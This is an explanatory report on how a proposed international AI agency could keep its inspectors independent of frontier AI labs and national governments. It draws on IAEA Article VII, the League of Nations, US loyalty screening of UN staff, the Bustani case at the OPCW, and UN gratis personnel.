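# Staff independence and conflict-of-interest rules for an international AI agency

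## Why would an international AI agency depend on people from AI companies and security services?

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would check how companies and governments build the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Its inspectors would visit data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run these systems. Other staff would review plans for large training runs (the months-long computations that produce a new model) and test finished models for dangerous abilities. Rules on staff independence would govern where staff may have worked before, what they may own, whose orders they may follow and what they may tell a former employer. These rules are difficult to set because most of the people who understand the technology best work for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, and many of those who know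 how to detect cheating by states work for national security agencies.

The usual model for an international AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives an "International AI Agency" the IAEA's three tasks of writing safety standards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. Under Belfield's plan, governments would first test models through their own institutes, pool the results, agree on standards at summits and compare what companies promise with what they do. Auditors would enter data centres as the last step, on a trial basis, to check whether anyone had tampered with monitoring features on the chips. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had earlier sketched an organisation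 that might audit developers and issue licences.

No body with these powers exists. The most similar are national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments. Araujo, Fort and Guest found that the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers (*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The European Union's AI Office does regulate, but only the EU market.

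At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the proposed contents, which include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models but no inspectorate. A day later, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should answer for their products as the makers of aircraft and medicines do, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He is calling for talks to begin, and he leaves office at the end of December.

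Staff rules drafted now would be for an agency that the United States, the country with most of the experts, has so far resisted. At a summit in New Delhi in February, the US delegation warned against centralised control of AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). In September, President Donald Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described as mainly about self-regulation.

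### How few people can do the work

The best-known estimate of the technical staff at the top AI companies is about 5,000 researchers. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The team counted the names listed in company publications. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors, Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 559. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek-V3 has 199 authors, Alibaba's Qwen3 has 177 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 168. The team rounded up from the total of 2,708 because Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count, and other companies may have suitable people too.

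They add that the group critical to frontier work is much smaller, "likely numbering in the hundreds". Their evidence is a 2025 interview with David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. When asked how many people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model, Luan said "sub-150".

This count is rough. It relies on contributor lists from 2024 and 2025, which don't show exactly who the companies employ, and nearly half of the 5,000 is an allowance for companies that nobody counted. Scher and colleagues also wanted to show that there are few enough researchers for governments to keep track of, not to estimate how many an agency could hire. Still, an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion much. An agency that wanted 200 people of this calibre would need one in 25 of the whole group, and 200 is more than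 the total number Luan had in mind. US companies account for 2,164 of the 2,708 names and Chinese companies for the other 544, so an agency that hoped to recruit from many countries would find these experts working for companies from only two.

An international AI agency would need inspectors who can judge what the machines are doing, and such people are scarce. They would have to tell whether a company is running the workload it declared, whether a modest training run uses a new method that makes the result more capable than the run's size suggests, and whether a lab set up its own safety test so that it would find nothing. People learn to make these judgements by doing frontier work, which very few places do. Belfield reckons that international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies. Much of the agency's other work doesn't require people from AI companies or security services,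 because any competent engineer can count chips, check seals and read power meters. Engineers are easier to find, as Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

Better instruments would reduce the number of inspectors the agency needs, but many of them are not ready, so the agency would have to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes on-site inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

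Governments have already begun hiring from this pool. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted dozens of researchers at the British institute, which had around £100 million, and around a dozen staff at the American one, which had $10 million. Critics they cite worried that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Recruiting from labs also takes people away from safety work there. Ho and colleagues doubted whether it would be worthwhile to draw safety researchers out of frontier labs for an international research project, and the same doubt applies to hiring them as inspectors.

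### Why security services come into it

Finding data centres that states have not declared is closer to intelligence work than to routine inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists methods that include satellite and infrared images, records from suppliers of specialised components, whistleblowers, and inspections of suspect sites. At known sites, inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras and check building designs for hidden rooms. The IAEA already does both, so an AI agency could train some of its own people. But states control most of the satellites and intercepts, and they employ many of the analysts who can interpret the results. Scher and colleagues assume that national intelligence agencies and police would do much of the searching for hidden chips.

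An agency would also need people with security clearances, which are government permissions to see secret information. Its testers would want to know whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, and they can't judge the model's answer without knowing the correct one. American law has restricted data on making nuclear weapons since 1946, so a tester without clearance could not lawfully see the information needed to check answers about them. Judging a lab's defences against theft raises the same difficulty, because the thieves of concern are foreign intelligence services. When Belfield wrote, no company met even the third of the five security levels set out by RAND, an American research organisation, and Belfield expected companies to need help from their own state's intelligence agencies to reach the top two. Some data centres are themselves secret. Scher and colleagues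 expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres, and would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites.

Only a government can grant a security clearance, and the government that grants it can revoke it. An inspector who needs a clearance to be useful therefore has a reason to keep her home government satisfied, even if it never contacts her.

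### Capture and conflicts of interest

Capture means steering a public body away from its mandate and towards the interests of those it oversees, or of one powerful member state. Most writing on capture in AI deals with companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports on researchers who searched news articles about large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture.

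Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that companies know more than their regulators, which find it hard not to defer to them. Fast innovation, a gap in knowledge and concentrated resources all raise the risk of capture, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), and AI has all of them. Citing a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, the same article observes that agencies often rely on people hired from the industry, who may bring its outlook with them. The movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees, in either direction, is called the revolving door. It happens because both employers need the same people. As *Both eyes open* (2023) notes, those qualified to work in the industry often have the qualifications and contacts to work for its regulator.

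Some writers conclude that a single regulator is a bad idea. *Both eyes open* argues for many private regulators with overlapping duties, because even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them, though the paper does not claim to solve the problem. This arrangement might make collusion harder, but it would not ease the shortage of experts, since the competing regulators would all be hiring from the same few thousand people.

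A conflict of interest belongs to a person, unlike capture, which happens to an institution. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly wealthy democracies, set out a widely used definition in guidelines it adopted as business and the public sector grew closer (OECD 2003). Under this definition, an official has a conflict of interest when private interests could improperly influence the performance of official duties. The conflict is actual when the interest bears on the official's present work, potential when it would do so after a change of duties, and apparent when a reasonable observer would suspect an influence that does not exist.

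A tester who owns shares in the lab whose model she is testing has an actual conflict of interest. If she managed the agency's office leases instead, the conflict would be only potential. Moving her to another lab's model would not be enough, since bad news for one lab can be good news for its rivals. A colleague who sold all his shares before joining but still has dinner with his old team may have only an apparent conflict. Apparent conflicts matter a lot in an international agency because its findings have to convince governments that distrust each other, and a government that dislikes a finding will search the inspector's CV for signs of bias.

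The OECD was writing for national civil services, where loyalty to one's own government is part of the job. For international civil servants, who answer only to their organisation, that loyalty is a conflict of interest. An AI agency's rules would therefore have to cover outside loyalties as well as private interests.

### Four ways to reach an official

An outside employer can influence an official through instructions, career prospects, money or access to information, and each of these needs a different kind of rule.

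| Channel | Example | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | A government tells the inspector it lent to go easy on a data centre at home. | A loyalty clause: a treaty article or oath that forbids staff to take outside instructions, often with a duty on states not to give them |
| Career prospects | A tester who hopes to join a frontier lab next year writes up a dangerous result as a minor one. | A cooling-off period, a time after leaving during which certain jobs or contacts are off limits |
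| Money | A reviewer with shares in a lab decides whether its next training run may go ahead. | Disclosure, followed by divestiture (selling the holding) or recusal (standing aside from the decision) |
| Access to information | An engineer on loan from one lab copies a rival's training methods during an inspection. | Confidentiality duties, and limits on which staff see which files |

An oath against taking instructions does little to stop officials from being swayed by their career prospects, because nobody has to instruct them. The tester in the example works out for herself what a future employer would like to read. *Both eyes open* mentions a cruder possibility, that companies find ways to reward regulators who approve their systems. Investigators can look for a reward, but an official's hope of a future job leaves no evidence, so the usual remedy is to restrict which jobs officials can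 take next.

Access to information is a separate problem because it can arise even when an official's judgement is sound. An inspector can report every violation correctly and still take home the layout of a competitor's data centre, and the published findings would not reveal this. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, faced a similar accusation. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own proposal. Belfield calls for research and pilot projects on inspection methods that do not reveal secrets. Even with a very good method, some staff would know things that their former or future employers would pay for.

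### Guarding against companies and guarding against states

Companies and states want different things from an inspector and have different ways to influence one. A frontier lab wants a lenient review, a look at a rival's methods, or a standard that suits its own way of working. A state wants its own companies and military sites left alone, everyone else's examined closely, and any intelligence the inspectors pick up. The lab can offer a salary and shares. The state controls the security clearance of an official on loan to the agency and the government job to which that official will return. As a member of the agency, it also has a say in how the agency is run.

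A rule that keeps out people from AI companies can make the agency more dependent on people from governments, and vice versa. If the agency bars anyone who has worked for a frontier lab in the past five years, it will still need people who can interpret a training run, and it will have to borrow them from government safety institutes, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. Most would come from the few governments with such people to spare. A ban on borrowed officials would send the agency back to the labs for recruits. Cooling-off periods also affect the two groups unequally. A lab researcher who may not return to the industry for two years gives up a great deal by joining, while a civil servant on loan gives up very little, because her old post is waiting and a rule about company jobs doesn't apply to it.

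An agency should hire university researchers, who have weaker ties to AI companies and security services, but this would only partly reduce its dependence on people from those organizations. Academics have had little chance to learn frontier work first-hand because, as Belfield points out, no academic group can raise the money for a frontier training run.

It may not always be possible to separate company staff from government staff. Belfield also explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. An engineer on loan from such a project would have both commercial and national loyalties, and an agency with separate rules for company and government staff would have to decide which rules applied to her.

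## What does a loyalty clause like Article VII of the IAEA Statute require, and who enforces it?

Most proposals for an international AI agency take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The loyalty clause in Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the treaty that set up the agency, forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency. This clause is part of one of the article's seven paragraphs. Most of the others set out who hires and directs the staff. Those rules matter just as much, because staff who obey only the agency are no more independent than the people who run it.

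Member governments run the IAEA through its Board of Governors and General Conference. The Board, a committee of member states, appoints the Director General for four years, and the General Conference, where each member has one vote, approves the choice. The Director General hires and organises the staff but works under the Board's authority and control. Ten of the Board's seats go to the members most advanced in atomic technology. If an AI agency reserved seats for the members most advanced in AI, the United States and China would sit on the body that supervises its head.

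The clause therefore protects staff from any single government, but not from governments acting together. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who has worked for the UN and NATO, finds that international organisations agree on little more than having staff of many nationalities who carry out the decisions of a governing body of several states, not the wishes of one country.

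Under Article VII, the agency should also keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1959) therefore allow fixed terms of up to five years and secondment (the temporary loan of an employee) as well as permanent posts. Short terms suit a technical agency because knowledge of AI quickly becomes outdated. With short terms, however, much of the staff will soon need other jobs, and many will look for them at AI labs or in governments.

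Article VII requires the IAEA to put efficiency, technical competence and integrity first when hiring. Subject to that, it must also pay "due regard" to members' contributions and to recruiting from as many regions as possible. This order of priority would cause trouble for an AI agency because US companies employ most of the known frontier researchers. An agency that hired strictly on competence could end up with a largely American inspectorate, which other members might not trust.

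Paragraph F contains the loyalty clause. While doing their jobs, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any source outside the agency, and they must avoid conduct that might reflect on their position. They may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned at work, except as their responsibilities to the agency require. An AI inspector would need that exception to tell her superiors how she knows that a lab is conducting a forbidden training run. In return, each member state promises to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them in it. Paragraph G adds that "staff" includes guards, which would be sensible at a data centre, where a guard who gives someone unauthorized access can do as much damage as a dishonest inspector.

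### Does the ban cover orders from a company?

The answer depends on which text the official has broken. Loyalty clauses are very similar, but they use different words to describe whose instructions officials may not take.

| Text | Forbidden source of instructions | Does it reach a company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| League of Nations staff regulations, 1922 | "any other authority" | Doubtful |
| IAEA Statute | "any source external to the Agency" | Yes |
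| IAEA oath | "any government or other authority external to the Agency" | Doubtful |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | "any Government or from any other source external to the Organization" | Yes |

A frontier lab is plainly a source external to the agency, but whether it is an "authority", as the oath puts it, is arguable. A lawyer defending an inspector who had taken orders from a lab could argue that "authority", coming straight after "government", means public bodies such as courts and ministries. That argument should fail at the IAEA, because Article VII makes the staff regulations subject to the Statute, which has wider wording. An AI agency that borrowed only the oath would not have that wider wording to rely on. It could easily make this mistake because the oath's wording is standard, appearing in both the current Director General's IAEA *Oath of Office* and the declaration in the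 International Training Centre of the ILO's *Chapter IV of the Centre's Staff Regulations*.

The Statute forbids staff to "seek or receive" instructions, while the oath forbids them to "seek or accept" them. The oath is fairer, because an inspector can't stop a former boss from sending her instructions, but she can refuse to follow them. Neither wording requires her to report them. An AI agency would want that requirement, since otherwise it would tend to learn only of botched attempts to influence its staff.

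Money from companies is easier to deal with. The IAEA's regulations bar staff from accepting any gift, favour, honour or pay from a government "or from any other source external to the Agency" without the Director General's approval, which he may give only in exceptional cases.

The more serious gap is that companies are not parties to the treaty, so unlike member states, they make no promise not to influence staff. A lab executive who pressures an inspector does not breach the clause, although an inspector who gives in does. States could close this gap by agreeing to make it an offence for companies under their jurisdiction to instruct or reward the agency's staff. If the agency issued licences, it could also make them conditional on good behaviour towards inspectors.

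### Where the clause came from

The idea that international staff should not take orders from any government is about a century old. Tavadian recounts that at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, some of those planning the League of Nations wanted a secretariat made up of national delegations. Each government would pay and direct its own people, and the Secretary-General would only coordinate. Eric Drummond, a British civil servant who became the first Secretary-General, wanted staff of many nationalities who answered to him alone. He argued that governments could rely on such staff to prepare discussions impartially and carry out decisions without national bias.

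The League's Council sided with Drummond in 1920, when it adopted a report by Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, under which staff had international duties and served only the League. Balfour also proposed that staff accept no honours or decorations while in office, even from their own countries, because these would weaken their sense of international allegiance. The staff regulations of 1922 included the ban on outside instructions.

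These rules bound the staff but not the states. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, did not mention independence, and it required the Council to approve every appointment. Tavadian finds no evidence that Council members blocked candidates. But in the late 1920s, governments began to press Drummond to hire their own officials. Italy and Germany pushed hardest, with some justification, since they had fewer nationals in the secretariat than Britain or France. As the original team left, diplomats on loan from Italy, Germany, Japan and Spain filled many of the posts.

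Article 100 of the UN Charter (1945) added a commitment by member states not to seek to influence the Secretary-General and his staff. According to Tavadian, this was the first such commitment. The IAEA adopted both this commitment and the staff's own duty of loyalty. The IAEA staff oath appeared in the Preparatory Commission's *Draft Provisional Staff Regulations* (1957), and the 1959 regulations repeated it word for word.

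### Discipline, immunity and tribunals

The Director General enforces the clause against staff, mainly through his power to dismiss them. Under the IAEA's 1959 regulations, he can end a permanent official's appointment if her conduct falls short of the integrity the Statute requires, but only after a special advisory board has considered the case. For heads of division and above, he must also consult the Board of Governors. He can dismiss consultants and staff on probation whenever he thinks it would serve the agency. Staff on fixed terms have no right to renewal, so he can also remove them by letting their contracts expire.

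The agency can also dismiss an official who lied to get the job, though this rule became narrower in its first two years. The Preparatory Commission would have allowed dismissal over any earlier fact that would have prevented the appointment had the agency known it. By 1959 the rule covered only facts that the official was obliged to disclose and had deliberately withheld or misreported. An AI agency with the later rule could dismiss an inspector for hiding shares in a lab only if it had required her to declare them when it hired her.

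Officials usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts. At the IAEA, this immunity exists for the agency's benefit. The Director General decides whether to waive it, and the Board decides whether to waive the Director General's own. If an AI inspector sold a lab's training methods to a rival, the head of her agency could waive her immunity so that a national prosecutor could charge her. The threat of prosecution is important for former officials because the IAEA's duty of secrecy still binds them after they leave, but the agency can no longer dismiss them.

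Administrative tribunals, by contrast, protect staff from the organisation. An international organisation normally also has immunity, so an official who is unfairly dismissed can't sue it in a national court. Many organisations instead accept the jurisdiction of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. As the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) sets out, it hears complaints that an organisation has broken the terms of an official's appointment. Without such a tribunal, a government could get rid of an inconvenient inspector by persuading her boss to dismiss her, and the ban on outside instructions would not protect her once he agreed.

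A tribunal of this kind hears cases that staff bring against their employer. It can't hear cases against member states, so it can't directly enforce the states' promise. The IAEA Statute has an article on settling disputes, and the General Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote. Both routes require other governments to confront the offending state, which they would rarely do over one inspector.

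### What an oath cannot reach

Even well-enforced rules on outside instructions address only some of what influences staff. Under the IAEA's regulations, staff are "not expected to give up their national sentiments" and need only show reserve and tact. This is realistic, since an agency can check whether an inspector took a call from her ministry, but not whether she gave a plant at home the benefit of the doubt because she wanted it to pass. It can only organize the work so that one person's sympathies don't decide the result, for example by sending teams of mixed nationality.

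The League's founders worried from the beginning about officials' hopes of a later job. In 1921 the Noblemaire Report, which the League's Assembly adopted, warned against recruiting mainly from national civil services. In Tavadian's summary, officials drawn from them might always be thinking about promotion at home and be tempted to take a national view. The report also recommended good pay, based on that of the best-paid national civil servants. That standard worked when governments were the main competitors for staff, but an AI agency would be competing with companies.

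Governments can also put pressure on officials when they go home. Some IAEA members have accepted the agency's immunities agreement with reservations about their own citizens. According to an IAEA list, Burkina Faso, which accepted the agreement in March 2025, grants no immunity on its territory to its citizens who work for the agency. Chile has a similar reservation for Chileans serving in Chile. An official from such a country can refuse her government's instruction while at IAEA headquarters in Vienna and then face its courts without immunity when she works at home.

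### How the United States screened its citizens at the UN

An early test of the members' promise not to interfere came in January 1953, when President Harry Truman set up loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN or had applied for jobs there. *Executive Order 10422* (Truman Library) presented the checks as help for the Secretary-General, citing the Charter and the advice a commission of jurists had given him on staffing.

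In its later form, the procedure began when the Secretary-General sent a candidate's name to the US Secretary of State. Officials searched government files, and if they found anything "derogatory", the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) carried out a full investigation. A loyalty board then held a hearing and advised whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government. The Secretary of State passed this opinion to the UN. The order also allowed the board to send the UN damaging information before the person had a chance to answer it.

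The screening was formally advisory, a point the government relied on in court, but in practice it worked as a veto. In *Hinton v. Devine*, a federal judge (Troutman, 1986) found congressional testimony in the record that the UN put no American on its payroll until the check was complete. According to the same testimony, only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds by 1963, but "in many instances they determine not to select for that particular reason". Dismissals were therefore a poor measure of the programme's effect, which fell mostly on people the UN never hired. According to the US National Archives, investigators linked very few of those they checked to communist groups, and in 1975 the FBI said that the main problem of subversion at the UN was Russians, not Americans.

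American officials could see the conflict with the Charter. In a mid-1960s Senate hearing, whose transcript is on govinfo, a committee lawyer recalled hearing that the State Department could not recommend whom to hire because of the UN's rule against control by member states. Instead, the department supplied the results of investigations under an agreement with the UN.

Two men who wanted to work for UN agencies brought the programme down. One was David Ozonoff, a doctor who had gone through a full FBI investigation in 1970 before the World Health Organization (WHO) hired him for six months to write a monograph. He wanted to work there again without another investigation, and an appeals court ruled in his favour. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, Judge Breyer (1984) held that the order was so broad that people who wanted a WHO job would avoid legal political speech, which the First Amendment to the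 US Constitution protects. He limited the ruling to WHO applicants.

William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer and author of books on China, received loyalty clearances in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to advise a UN grassland project in Inner Mongolia. In 1983 he needed a fourth, which the US government granted only after about 20 months, and the delay lost him that year's contract. He returned to the project anyway, as an employee of the Chinese government.

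The government told the court that Americans in international organisations were "de facto" representatives of the United States. It also argued that the screening stopped an organisation from wrongly assuming that a particular American on a balanced team represented US interests. Both arguments treat staff as national delegates, a model the League rejected in 1920. On 8 April 1986, Troutman found the whole order unconstitutional and barred the government from advising any international organisation on a citizen's loyalty. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) reports that the government then moved to drop its appeal.

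The screening lasted 33 years, until US courts ended it on constitutional grounds. Neither ruling relied on the UN Charter, and the organisations had cooperated throughout. Breyer noted that WHO had maintained a screening agreement with the United States since 1953, apparently its only one with any country. A citizen of a state whose courts can't overrule its security services would have had no comparable remedy.

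The programme also exposed a weakness in the wording of Article VII, which bars states from influencing staff "in the discharge of their duties". A government that vets applicants can argue that applicants are not yet staff and have no duties to discharge. An AI treaty would need to extend the ban to hiring, renewal and promotion.

### The removal of José Bustani

The second test concerned José Bustani, a Brazilian who in 1997 became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons. In 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. On 28 February 2002, the US representative asked him to resign. The United States, a major funder of the organisation, accused him of poor financial management, destroying staff morale and a lack of transparency.

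When Bustani stayed in office, the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the Executive Council on 21 March. The motion failed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining, well short of the required two-thirds. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference of all member states. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, which meant that slightly fewer than half of the states present had voted to remove him.

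Bustani complained to the ILO tribunal, alleging that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he remained and that the Conference had given in to political pressure. The OPCW replied that his dismissal was a political decision, which no staff tribunal could review, and that an organisation can't function when its members have lost confidence in its head. This argument has some merit, because member states need some way to remove a bad Director General. *Casenote*, a journal commentary on the case, notes that the chief officer of an international organisation is more than an employee, which makes judicial review of such a dismissal contentious.

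The Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani in July 2003. It treated him as an international civil servant like any other, and his dismissal as an administrative decision even if the motives were political. It found that the stated reasons were "extremely vague" and that he had no procedural guarantee. A fixed term helps keep an agency head independent, and if the states that appoint him could end it at will, every official would be exposed to pressure and political change. The tribunal would still allow dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body.

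The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give back to the OPCW for technical assistance to developing countries. He had not asked for his job back, and almost 15 months had passed since the dismissal.

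The ruling was a clear win for legal protection but a weak deterrent, because the OPCW, which all its members fund, paid the damages. The tribunal found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, but it did not need to decide whether American pressure amounted to a misuse of authority, and it did not confirm the alleged threat over funding. A government that wanted to remove the head of an AI agency during a dispute over one of its labs might consider the removal worth three years' salary in damages.

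An AI treaty could make the Director General harder to remove by listing the grounds for removal, requiring an independent body to find that one of them applied before any vote, and keeping the Director General in office until then. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its Director-General one renewal, but Article VII of the IAEA Statute sets no limit, so an IAEA Director General can always have a reason to please the Board in the hope of another term. A single, longer term would remove that reason.

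### What a host state could do with clearances and visas

A government can control which of an AI agency's inspectors enter the country without having any of them dismissed. The United States would have this power wherever the agency had its headquarters, because inspectors would have to travel to American labs and data centres. Tavadian counts refusing immigration papers and declaring officials unwelcome among the ways states erode the independence of international staff. Refusing a visa to the one specialist in a particular chip would weaken an inspection without formally breaching the right to inspect.

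Visas can also give a host state leverage over people it has already admitted. For decades, long-serving UN staff in the United States could apply for permanent residence when they retired. IPS's *UN Staffers Face Threat of Being Forced Out of the US* (2023) reported that this route was in jeopardy, so retirees might have to return to their home countries. There is no sign that the US government was trying to influence anyone's work, but an inspector who hopes to retire near her children in the host country has a reason not to annoy the government that decides whether she can stay.

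Security clearances would be even more useful to a host state. If part of a model test involves nuclear secrets, the host could insist that only people it has cleared take part, and governments mostly clear their own citizens. Americans would then run the most sensitive tests of American models, and Chinese staff those of Chinese models. Hinton's case suggests that a government wouldn't have to refuse a clearance, since a candidate can lose the post if the answer is slow.

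Host states have reason to want some control. *It's Time to Curb U.N.-Based Spies* (Geran, 1984), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cited an FBI claim that about a third of the Soviet-bloc staff in the UN Secretariat used their freedom to travel in the United States for espionage. Many Soviet staff were seconded by their government. The paper was advocacy, but no government would let foreign inspectors near a frontier lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without checking who they were.

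A treaty could let a host state object to an inspector but limit how it does so. The host would have a fixed number of days to object and would give its reasons to an independent panel. If it rejected more than a set number of people, the agency would report it to the other members. Missing the deadline would count as consent. The loyalty programme most clearly lacked this last rule. Its opinions were only advice, but the UN's food agency told Hinton that it could not complete his appointment until the opinion arrived.

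## Can an agency safely borrow staff from governments and companies?

A loyalty clause like the IAEA's binds an agency's staff, but many people who work for international organisations are not staff. They are on loan from a government or another employer and return to it after a limited time. An AI agency would find such loans hard to refuse, since they may be the quickest way to get people who understand frontier models.

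The influence a government or company keeps over staff it lends depends on who pays them, who directs their work and who controls their next job.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondment on an agency contract | The agency or the lender, depending on the agreement | The agency, because the person joins its staff | A return to the lender |
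| Gratis personnel, whom the IAEA calls "cost-free experts" | The lender | The agency from day to day, though the lender is still the employer | A return to the lender |
| Consultancy | The agency | The agency, within an agreed task | Whatever work the consultant finds |

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the first arrangement. Gopakumar (2017), in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, explains that WHO, the lender and the employee are all parties to the agreement, and that the employee is on WHO's staff until the loan ends. Under WHO's staff manual, borrowed staff may not start before accepting a letter of appointment, and may not work in a country office in their own country. By the same logic, an AI agency would not send a borrowed engineer to inspect the lab that lent her.

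Gratis personnel have looser ties to the organisation. In a report summarised in a UN (1997) press release, the Secretary-General acknowledged that most of them remained employees of their governments. The UN's loyalty clause, Article 100 of its Charter, therefore did not apply to them, and they were not accountable to him. Those who signed a service agreement took on similar duties, but the UN had no agreement at all with some individuals. The Secretariat also accepted most of the people whom governments nominated without doing its own checks of their background or qualifications.

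Consultants are a borderline case. The IAEA had 280 of them on 1 June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). It hires them as individuals, not as representatives of a company, for tasks with a set end date. But a consultant on leave from a lab has much the same ties as a borrowed employee.

### Why agencies borrow

Agencies often borrow people because they can't afford to hire them. In the 1990s, UN managers sought free staff to make up for shrinking budgets. Pakistan's delegate found it "rather intriguing" that some states made voluntary contributions while failing to pay what they legally owed (UN, 1997). The IAEA is still short of money. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency said budget constraints had delayed recruitment.

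Borrowing is also fast. The US delegate told the same UN debate that regular hiring would never have filled the posts in time, which could have put missions at risk. Some of the borrowed staff, such as the lawyers and investigators who worked for the tribunals on Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, had skills the UN lacked. A new AI agency would probably start with an unsettled budget, slow hiring and very few qualified applicants, so it would have all of these reasons to borrow staff.

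Borrowed staff cost an agency money even when their governments pay their salaries. The UN calculated that offices, equipment, travel and administration for 124 borrowed military officers, including one-time setup costs, came to about a third of the salaries their governments paid. It charged lenders 13% for support, but some governments refused to pay, arguing that the UN was already getting a bargain.

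### When a borrowed official wants to stay

A government that lends officials to an international agency keeps some control over their careers unless they can stay at the agency without its consent. Many Soviet nationals at the UN were on loan from their government.

A UN employee named Yakimetz was on a temporary contract, on secondment (loan) from government service, and wanted a permanent post. In *Yakimetz v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard complaints by UN staff, had to decide whether the secondment legally prevented the UN from considering him for one.

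The case then went to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which gave its advisory opinion on 27 May 1987. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* describes the dispute as essentially about whether the UN had given Yakimetz "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment, as a General Assembly resolution required. The Court let the Tribunal's judgement against him stand, but three judges dissented (International Court of Justice, *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333*, 1987). Schwebel, one of the three, relied heavily on the letters between Yakimetz and the Secretary-General.

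A right to be considered is weak protection for a borrowed inspector. Suppose her findings anger the government that lent her, and it asks for her back. If the agency agrees, she returns to an employer she has offended, and she would have known this could happen when she wrote the report. An AI treaty could state that the agency alone decides whether to renew or extend an appointment and must give written reasons when it refuses. This would help only inspectors who want to stay at the agency.

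### How the UN came to depend on lent staff

By October 1996, governments and other lenders were supplying the UN with about 440 "type II" gratis personnel, a category that excludes interns and government-sponsored junior staff. They included 141 military officers in the peacekeeping department, 87 people at the two tribunals and 66 in humanitarian affairs. Another 112, from 16 countries, worked for UNSCOM, the Iraq weapons commission. The Secretary-General conceded that the UN could no longer carry out some of its activities without such help.

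About 80% of the UN's gratis personnel, staff lent to it for free, came from developed countries. The UN's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) lists 37 Americans and one Chinese national among the 334 type II personnel outside UNSCOM in March 1997. At the international tribunal for Rwanda, one government, the Netherlands, paid for 21 of the 34 gratis personnel, including six Canadians.

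Tanzania's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, complained that only states that could afford to support people in New York could lend staff. He added that some of the borrowed staff represented the Secretary-General in dealings with member states although they were not accountable to him, and that some got preference for permanent jobs. Pakistan's delegate argued that the UN had in effect subcontracted whole departments to a few members, citing peacekeeping, where 125 of 143 military officers were on loan.

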